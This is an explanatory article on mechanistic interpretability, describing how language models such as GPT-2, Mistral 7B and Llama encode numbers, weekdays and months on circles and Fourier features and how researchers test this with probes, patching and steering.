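# How language models represent quantities as circles, helices and curves

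## Numbers as points in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. For each piece of the input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many trained models represent quantities as geometric shapes in these activations. The days of the week lie in order around a circle, whole numbers lie on several circles at once, and a count of the characters in a line of text lies on a curve that winds through several dimensions. In a few cases, researchers have traced how a model computes with such shapes, down to single neurons. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain what a network does by its internal parts and calculations. Most of the models they studied appeared between 2021 and 2024, so the findings may not apply to today's strongest models.

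Researchers were looking for such structure before the current kind of model existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman plotted the path of a small network's internal state as it processed a sentence word by word. Studies from 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths.

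### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which first split text into tokens: words, parts of words or short strings of digits. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 361, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one for each from 0 to 999. Both models therefore receive 17 as a single arbitrary vocabulary entry, which doesn't show that 17 is odd or that it comes after 16. They have to learn such properties during training.

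The network swaps each token for a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, and each of them adds its output to the vector:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^l$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what attention adds and $m^l$ is what the MLP adds. The running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

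An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token up to that point, then takes the inner product of the query with every key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). It turns the results into weights that sum to one and adds the weighted sum of those tokens' contents to the current token's stream. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, so if a prompt ends "six months after August is", heads must carry the information about "six" and "August" to the last word.

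The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) and adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

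### Features as directions

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction in the space stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from that finding to its current form, which dates from 2022. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a film review or the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. How far the activation extends along the direction gives the feature's strength.

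The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that *all* features are directions, and a weak version, that *some* are. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is hard to refute, while the strong one already has counterexamples, including the circles for weekdays and months and the spirals for numbers.

A feature can seem nonlinear, though, because researchers tested for the wrong distinction. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers looked for a direction in its activations that separated black pieces from white ones, they classified the pieces correctly only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they looked for "my piece" against "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The activations did represent the board as directions, but according to whose piece was on each square rather than its colour.

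*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that a model's state is a sum of a few representations out of a great many. The paper uses circular representations to dispute the first claim but keeps the second. A circle needs two dimensions, and no rotation of the axes splits it into two independent features, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position. The circle still lies in a flat plane, which other components of the model can read with ordinary weighted sums. A curve or surface along which a quantity varies continuously is usually called a feature manifold.

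### Three ways to store the numbers from 1 to 100

A network could represent a number between 1 and 100 in its residual stream by giving each possible number its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Reading the number would then take only one weighted sum per possible number, but the code would take up 100 dimensions. Every number would also be equally far from every other, so 50 would be no closer to 51 than to 3, and nothing the network learned about 50 would help with 51. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers below 113. Its residual stream had 128 dimensions, which 113 separate directions would have nearly filled, but the trained network relied on about ten.

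At the other extreme, a model could place numbers along a straight line, with $n$ at $n$ times some fixed vector. This preserves order and distance and needs only one dimension. But any weighted sum of a point's coordinates either rises or falls along the whole line, so a neuron cannot use one such sum to respond to 50 but not to 20 or 80. Nor can a weighted sum separate odd numbers from even ones.

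*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between these drawbacks, in which models represent numbers along a one-dimensional curve that bends through a few dimensions of the stream. The simplest such curve is a circle with the numbers spaced 3.6 degrees apart. A weighted sum can then peak at any chosen number. Along the direction of 50, for example, number $n$ scores $\cos(3.6° \times (n-50))$, which is 1 at 50, zero at 25 and 75, and −1 at 100. The peak is very blunt (49 still scores 0.998) because the circle uses only two dimensions. Adding dimensions in which the curve turns faster makes the peak sharper.

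### A code made of remainders

One way to add faster turns is to put the same number on several circles at once. On a circle of period $T$ the number $n$ sits at the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

and comes back to the same point every $T$ steps, so the circle holds the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$. Each coordinate, a direction whose activation goes up and down with $n$ as a sine or cosine wave, is a Fourier feature. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from an interpretability company, takes 17 as its example, on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

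| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle of 17 | Step from 17 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 3.6° |

The circle of period 10 represents a number's last digit. The circle of period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even, and it is really a line because it has only two occupied points. The numbers 17 and 67 coincide on the three small circles and are on opposite sides of the large one. The numbers 17 and 18 are very close together on the large circle but as far apart as possible on the smallest.

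Strictly speaking, most of these circles are redundant. The circle of period 100 alone gives every number up to 100 its own position, and the remainders by 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. Goodfire calls the reason for the extra circles something of an open question, and suggests that large circles are imprecise, so the small ones help distinguish nearby numbers. That seems plausible, because 17 and 18 are so close together on the largest circle.

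Such codes also make addition simple, because each circle's values can be added separately, without carrying. For 17 + 5, the circle of period 10 gives 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2; the circle of period 5 gives 2 + 0 = 2; and the circle of period 2 gives 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 0. The only number up to 100 that has these remainders and lies at 22 on the large circle is 22. Engineers call a closely related scheme a residue number system.

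*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares transformers with older kinds of network and with simple word embeddings. All of them learn number features with periods 2, 5 and 10, but a linear classifier can read off a number's remainder after division by the period in only some of the models.

### The Clock algorithm

A network could add two positions on a circle by adding their angles, as on a clock face. Suppose the months are 30 degrees apart, with January at 30 degrees and December at 360. August is then at 240 degrees, and moving forward six months adds 180 degrees, for a total of 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of February.

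A network has no angles to add, only coordinates. It holds the angle $x$ as the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$, and it needs the pair for $x+y$. School trigonometry supplies it:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

August is at $(-0.5, -0.866)$ and six is at $(-1, 0)$. The first line gives $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.866)(0) = 0.5$, and the second gives $(-0.866)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.866$. The result, $(0.5, 0.866)$, is the point at 60 degrees. To read out the answer, the network scores each candidate month at angle $z$ by $\cos(x+y-z)$. February gets 1, January and March get 0.866, and August gets −1.

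Each term on the right of those two identities is the product of a coordinate from one input and a coordinate from the other. This is awkward for a transformer because its residual stream only adds. Adding the points for August and six gives a point in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between them, which is July. The Clock therefore needs a component that multiplies. An attention head can do this because it multiplies contents from one token by weights that depend on another, and a gated MLP can also multiply. Plain ReLU neurons can only approximate a product, by combining many linear pieces.

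Nanda and colleagues found the Clock, one possible method of addition, in a one-layer transformer far smaller than a language model. Its only task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. Others had reported in 2022 that networks of this sort learn circular codes. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. In the trained weights they found the numbers on five circles, each with its own step size. One circle would not be enough, because on any single circle of 113 points some wrong answer sits 3.2 degrees from the right one and scores 0.998 against its 1. That wrong answer differs from circle to circle, so when the network adds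 up the five scores, only the right answer has scored high on every circle.

The best evidence came from removing frequencies from the model's outputs. Removing any one of the five raised the error significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the rest had been adding mild noise.

The name "Clock" comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with the attention weights held constant. Both networks put the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, while the other used what they called the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the sum that looked useless above.

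August plus six makes February, and the midpoint between the two inputs is at 210 degrees. January plus one also makes February, and its midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. In general, all pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, a midpoint falls in. It can treat opposite points alike by taking an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. The method fails when the two inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. April plus ten should also give February, but April is at 120 degrees and ten is at 300, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint for August plus two, which should give October, is also the centre. The Clock scores an answer by $\cos(x+y-z)$, and the Pizza multiplies this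 by $|\cos((x-y)/2)|$, which shrinks to zero as the inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues checked the outputs of the constant-attention network one circle at a time, and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of their variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network compensated for the method's failures by using more circles. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

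*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that small networks trained on modular addition tend to reach a common shape at the output but differ in how they first line up the two inputs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication, where earlier analyses had found all frequencies at once because they put the numbers in the wrong order. Writing each number as a power of a fixed base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the circuit is again a simple addition on circles.

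None of this settles what a large model does with months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as a circle but does not use that circle for addition.

### Looking at activations and changing them

The Clock and the Pizza begin from the same circles, so a plot of the circles cannot show which one a model uses. Most such plots come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers plot the points along the first two or three directions. PCA can also produce shapes that mean little. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that PCA returns waves when applied to signals that merely vary smoothly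 in time or space, and that plots of one wave against another often look meaningful. Plots of number activations carry the same risk, since neighbouring numbers tend to have similar activations. Even a real shape may play no part in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 which found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U, but that the U had no causal role.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the number of characters so far in a line, in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance. The model represents the count on a curve, although the probe's result alone would suggest a straight line. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that probes also do well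 on networks with random weights, so careful studies run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy alone does not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model saw a few worked examples of a task in its prompt. A probe could identify the task from the activations with 100 per cent accuracy, but transplanting the activations at any single position into another prompt transferred the task 0 per cent of the time. The task transferred only when the activations at nearly all the example positions were transplanted together. The model was therefore using the information, but it was spread across those positions in a way the probe did not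 reveal.

Dictionary features let researchers study a model's activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild those activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Two variants are transcoders, which span an MLP, and crosscoders, which span several layers. Researchers name each direction after training by looking at which inputs activate it. A curve does not fit neatly into such a dictionary and tends to appear as a family of features that each cover one stretch of it.

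To test whether a model uses what these tools reveal, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component or a set of directions, as Nanda and colleagues did with the frequencies they identified. This needs a comparison with removing the same number of random directions, since removing any directions may worsen performance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the removed directions may also carry other features.

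Patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. For example, a researcher can run a model on 17 + 5, store the vector at "17", and substitute it for the vector at "40" when the model runs on 40 + 5. If the answer changes from 45 to 22, that vector carries the first number into the sum. Researchers can also test the proposed shape itself by patching only the part of the vector that lies in the plane of a circle, or by substituting an idealised point computed from a formula.

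Steering shifts a model's activations along chosen directions to change its output in a predicted way. If a model has just computed 17 and the circles represent its answer, rotating the activation on every circle to its position for 18 should make the model output 18.

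## Circles for days of the week and months of the year

Researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition, and hints of them in language models. Engels and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show that a language model depends on such a circle for its answers. They studied three open models: OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, Mistral 7B from 2023 and Meta's Llama 3 8B from 2024. They needed a definition before searching for circles, because any two directions in activation space span a plane, and most planes contain only two unrelated features.

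### When a feature needs two dimensions

A model might store a town's position with one direction for latitude and another for longitude. The two directions span a plane, but latitude gives little information about longitude, so a researcher loses nothing by treating them as two features. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature like this separable. A model might also give each dog breed its own direction, so that a sentence about a poodle activates only the poodle direction. The breeds then form a mixture, a set of features that never occur together.

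Formally, a feature $\mathbf{f}$ assigns each input a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ divide its coordinates into two parts,

$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix}$$

that meet one of two conditions. Either $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, or the points fall into two groups that do not overlap, with $\mathbf{b}$ at zero throughout one of them. If no rotation and shift can achieve either, the feature is irreducible.

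Points spread evenly around a circle pass this test. They are not separable, because a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions however the axes are rotated. They are not a mixture either, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so a whole group of them can't lie on one line.

Real activations are noisy and never fit such conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close a cloud of points comes to each. They used two indices:

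$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},c}\ P\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ uses mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. For a two-dimensional cloud of points, the researchers computed the mutual information at 1,000 rotation angles and kept the lowest value. Despite the index's name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points that fits inside one narrow, straight band. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line.

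A synthetic circle scored 2.68 bits for separability, and the best band contained 18 per cent of its points. The weekday points from GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 47.5 per cent. They are less reducible than the typical group of features in the same model, but much more reducible than an ideal circle. One reason for the gap from the ideal is that the weekday points cluster at seven separate spots, so a band through two of the spots contains many points. Read strictly, the definition would count seven exact points as a mixture, because some line through Monday always misses the other six days. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the indices are purely statistical and give only a degree of reducibility, possibly a subjective one. They considered a definition based on interventions, but it would have needed a fixed set of prompts, and they wanted a method that could search without one.

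They used this definition to revise the usual picture of a model's state as a sum of features, allowing each feature to occupy its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. They proved that the number of such subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions available. But their upper and lower bounds are far apart, and if the true number is close to the lower bound, training would strongly favor giving each feature as few dimensions as possible.

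### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

The search began with a sparse autoencoder, whose training penalises it for using many dictionary directions at once. Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but both must then be active for almost every point. With ten directions spaced around the circle, only the few nearest to a point need to be active, which lowers the penalty. In a toy experiment on a plain circle, the sparsity penalty was 1.93 with two directions and 1.27 with ten. A circle therefore appears in the dictionary as a family of similar directions.

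To find such families, the researchers clustered the dictionary's decoder vectors (the directions it adds together to rebuild an activation) by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They then ran the model's activations through the autoencoder again, rebuilding them with only the directions in one cluster and dropping any activation that used none of those directions. They plotted the rebuilt points along their principal components and computed the two indices. On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

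For GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them by eye. In three of these, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In a ranking of all 1,000 clusters by a score that combined the indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

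The dictionary for layer 8 of Mistral 7B was larger, with 65,536 directions. The researchers linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and cut the links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found only the days and the months clearly interesting. A few other words also lay on these circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

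The circles usually appear along the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, which also sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone. It is unclear why so few clusters gave a readable shape. Engels and colleagues suggest that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that their clustering may miss some, or that few may exist.

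### Two days from Monday

To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers wrote prompts that amount to modular addition. One weekday prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", which the model should complete with "Wednesday". There are 49 weekday prompts, which combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts have the same form and combine twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. The researchers took the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

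| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance on the addition problems, so a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to use the circle to add. Llama and Mistral failed almost completely when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

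The two larger models made different kinds of errors. Mistral's answer was exactly one step short in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and 17 of its 19 month errors, and it missed all seven prompts that asked for seven days from a given day. A rotation that stops slightly too early would produce this pattern, but so would counting the starting day as day one. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, often far from the right day, which is hard to attribute to a faulty rotation.

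### Moving a day around the circle

In both larger models, the activations at the token for the starting day form a circle in many layers. The researchers intervened by moving a prompt's day to another place on that circle. They trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the activations onto an ideal circle. To make the model treat a prompt about two days from Monday as if it said Thursday, they calculated where Thursday belongs on the circle and moved the activation there, using only the label and no activations from a real Thursday prompt. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, because other parts of the vector might still have encoded Monday. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

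They did this for every prompt and every alternative starting point, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model. They compared this with three other operations on the same token: replacing the whole vector with the one from a real run on the target day, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole vector with the average. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new target answer.

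In the early layers of both models, moving the day on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector, especially on the weekday task. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 of Mistral's 32. Attention heads in those layers copy the day to the last token of the prompt, so changes made at the original token in later layers come too late to affect the answer.

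Intervening on the circle usually also worked better than patching the five principal components that contain it. But the two interventions treated the rest of the vector differently. The five-component patch left it unchanged, including any remaining traces of the old day, while the circle intervention averaged those traces away. The comparison with patching the whole vector is therefore more informative, and it shows that two dimensions are nearly enough to specify the day.

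The circle in these experiments came from a probe trained on the task itself. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the plane that the autoencoder had found in ordinary text. In layer 8 the average difference was −2.01, a somewhat weaker effect than in the probe's plane. When they applied the same two planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, but the probe's plane gave 0.03, so the new answer had not overtaken the old one. The plane from ordinary text seems closer to what the model uses across layers.

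In layer 5 of Mistral, they also moved the day's representation to positions where no real day lies, using 100 angles and distances from the circle's center of zero to twice its radius. They recorded the model's top answer at each position for durations of two to five days. The answers indicated that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

### One circle or seven directions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first released their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the word "linear" prompted discussion. Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's definition of a linear representation had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature becomes stronger as its vector becomes longer.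 Olah thought the second claim was far more important, because researchers could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but they would have to rethink a great deal, including how to interpret a network's weights, if features were not mathematically linear.

The weekday circle fits Olah's mathematical sense of "linear", which requires each point of a feature's shape to move along a straight ray towards zero as the feature weakens. The cone that Engels and colleagues describe has this property. They agreed with the distinction and changed their paper's title to say "One-Dimensionally Linear", since their circles lie in a plane but not along a line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) later describes curved, multi-dimensional representations as compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

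The new title leaves open whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features. Each day has its own ray from the centre, and a probe for Tuesday would find that ray without needing the others. Olah thought it plausible that any multi-dimensional feature could be described as several one-dimensional ones, so the dispute is about which description is more natural.

Sparse autoencoders can't show whether a model represents weekdays as a continuous circle or as separate features, because we would expect a dictionary with a separate feature for Monday in either case. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can slightly reduce their training loss by tiling a perfectly continuous circle with many narrow features, and may fail to learn rarer features as a result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders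 Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds the same kind of tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, where individual dictionary features respond to limited stretches of the weekday shape.

The order of the days is better evidence that the model doesn't represent them as seven unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, and these overlaps are an unwanted side effect with no meaning. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the days could then lie in any arrangement, yet they lie in calendar order, presumably because of how they occur in text. A list of the seven features and the inputs that activate them would omit this order. The post concludes that the positions of features carry information the model probably uses, and that superposition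 alone doesn't explain these positions.

Olah also proposed looking at what lies between the days. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and repeated it with "morning" and "evening". They projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane for the weekday names alone. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, as expected if the circle is continuous. But the plot covered only a few short phrases, near the end of the network, and they did not test whether the shifts affected the model's answers.

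Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reached the opposite conclusion. They steered activations along the weekday circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps and was least sensitive to a small push at each of the seven days. They also looked for anything that would fill the gaps between the days, but time of day, uncertainty about the day and ordinary text all failed to do so. Their evidence is stronger on this point because it covers behaviour as well as position, and it makes the weekdays look like seven separate states in calendar order. The sweep by Engels and colleagues does not contradict this, because it recorded only the model's top answer, which would change in steps whether or not the states were separate.

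Weekdays may be a poor case for testing continuity, because people seldom write about a time between Monday and Tuesday. Modell studied how Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and found that the representations lie along a curve. Steering along the curve influenced the year the model gave when completing a prompt about a release date.

### What happens after the day leaves the circle

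All the interventions on the circle changed the starting day at its own token, before the model had combined it with the duration. They show that the circle carries the input, but not that the model adds angles to get the answer. Neurons in later layers could instead detect Monday from its position on the circle and apply a rule that maps Monday and "two" to Wednesday. The weekday task has only 49 pairs, so a table of such rules would be small. Under either method, changing Monday to Thursday on the circle would change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

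By patching one component at a time, Engels and colleagues found that MLPs first process the day and the duration at their own tokens, a few attention heads copy the results to the last token, and MLPs there produce the answer at around layers 20 to 25. To check that attention was not doing the addition, they tried to predict the output of each of the ten most influential heads at the last token from the starting day and the duration separately. For most heads before layer 25, adding the correct answer as a predictor improved the fit very little, which suggests that these heads only carry the inputs. One head in layer 19 was an exception, since adding the answer raised the share of variance explained from 40 to 66 per cent on the months task.

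At the last token, the two inputs dominate the main principal components, so the answer forms no visible circle there. When the researchers subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone and the duration alone, the remainder in layer 25 of Mistral formed a very clear circle of answers, from Monday to Sunday. This circle added only half a percentage point to the variance explained in layer 19, but 9 points in layer 25 and 14 in layer 29. For months in Llama, the activations also contained a second circle, which repeats every six months, and a signal for whether the answer was an odd or an even month.

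Engels and colleagues took the circle of answers as evidence that the late MLPs may use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. This is weak evidence, because a table of rules would produce the same circle if its answers were written in a representation where the days already lie in order. Feucht and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B does not perform addition on its circle of months.

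## Fourier features for addition in GPT-2 XL

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced which components of a language model matter when it does arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) then gave the first detailed account of what a pretrained model's components contribute to ordinary addition. They found that some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly determine its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

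The researchers mainly studied GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) to add two whole numbers from 0 to 260, in wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93." They stopped at 260 so that every answer would fit in one token, because GPT-2 XL has single tokens only for numbers up to 520. They trained it on 27,400 problems, and it got 99.74 per cent right on a final test of 3,420 others.

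Zhou and colleagues tracked how an answer develops using the logit lens, which computes the logits after any chosen layer instead of only after the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit was seldom the right answer but often within 10 of it. The exact answer emerged in later layers. They took this as evidence against simple recall, because they would expect recall to produce the answer directly in one layer, as an MLP can when a model names a country's capital.

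### Waves over the candidate answers

The logit lens also works for the vector that a single component adds to the residual stream. It gives a score for each number from 0 to 520, and a high score means the component makes that number more likely as the answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Other components raised the scores of all numbers close to 108.

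A Fourier transform separates these patterns. It rewrites the 521 scores as a sum of waves, where wave number $k$ goes up and down $k$ times between 0 and 520 and so has a period of $520/k$. If $L_n$ is the score of number $n$, the size of wave $k$ is, up to a constant,

$$A_k = \sqrt{\Big(\sum_n L_n\cos\tfrac{2\pi k n}{520}\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_n L_n\sin\tfrac{2\pi k n}{520}\Big)^2}$$

The first sum is large if the scores rise and fall in step with a cosine of that period, and the second is large if they do so with a sine. Together they detect the wave wherever its peaks are. A layer that gives even numbers higher scores than odd numbers has a large $A_{260}$, because the 260th wave has a period of 2.

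A low-frequency wave has a long period and changes little from one number to the next. The wave of period 520 has one broad peak in the whole range, so it can raise the scores of numbers around 108 but barely distinguishes 108 from 109. A high-frequency wave has a short period and repeats often. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 8, 18, 98 and 118, so it indicates a number's last digit but not its size. Zhou and colleagues set the boundary between low and high frequencies at $k = 50$, a period of 10.4, so the period-10 wave is just inside the high-frequency band.

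When wave sizes were averaged over all test problems for the last 15 layers, the waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were by far the largest in the high-frequency band, in both attention and MLPs. A wave that repeats every 2.5 also repeats every 5, so on whole numbers it is another signal for the remainder after division by 5. The MLPs also had some strong low-frequency waves, but attention had none.

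### How the waves pick out 108

For 15 + 93, the researchers kept only the five largest waves in the model's final scores, and the sum of those five still peaked at 108. A simplified version with four waves of equal height shows why so few are enough. Three of them have periods of 2, 5 and 10 and peak exactly at 108. The fourth has a period of 520 and peaks nearby, at 111.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
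|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 3.988 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.999 | 1.117 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 3.999 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 111 | −1 | −0.809 | −0.309 | 1.000 | −1.118 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 3.996 |

The short waves rule out 107, 110 and 111 by a wide margin but cannot separate 108 from 98 or 118. The broad wave separates those three because 108 is closest to its peak. The margin between them is thin here because the example has only one broad wave, which is no taller than the others. A model can widen this margin with taller waves, or with additional ones that fall off faster.

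The broad wave doesn't need to be accurate, since 108 still scores highest if the wave peaks anywhere between 103 and 113. This helps because it is hard for a network to place such a wave exactly. Zhou and colleagues compare the task to sorting answers into 520 classes, whereas a wave of period 2 requires only two. They tested both extremes by removing every wave except one from the outputs of all the components. With only the wave of period 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59 per cent of the time. With only the wave of period 520, more than 96 per cent of its answers were wrong, but they were scattered in a bell curve around the right ones.

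We can also use the example to predict how such a system would fail. If the broad peak shifts to 114, the answer becomes 118, which is off by exactly 10. If the short waves disappear, the answer becomes 111, which is close but has the wrong last digit.

### Removing one band at a time

The researchers tested these predictions by filtering what the components write to the stream. Take a component that adds the vector $x$. The filter replaces $x$ with the closest vector $y$ whose scores contain none of the unwanted waves:

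$$\min_y \lVert y-x\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B\,F\,W^U y = 0$$

Here $W^U$ converts a vector into scores for the numbers, $F$ converts the scores into waves, and $B$ selects the band to remove. They applied the filter to every attention output, every MLP output or both, and measured the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Without any filter, the accuracy was 99.74 per cent.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
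|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High-frequency | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

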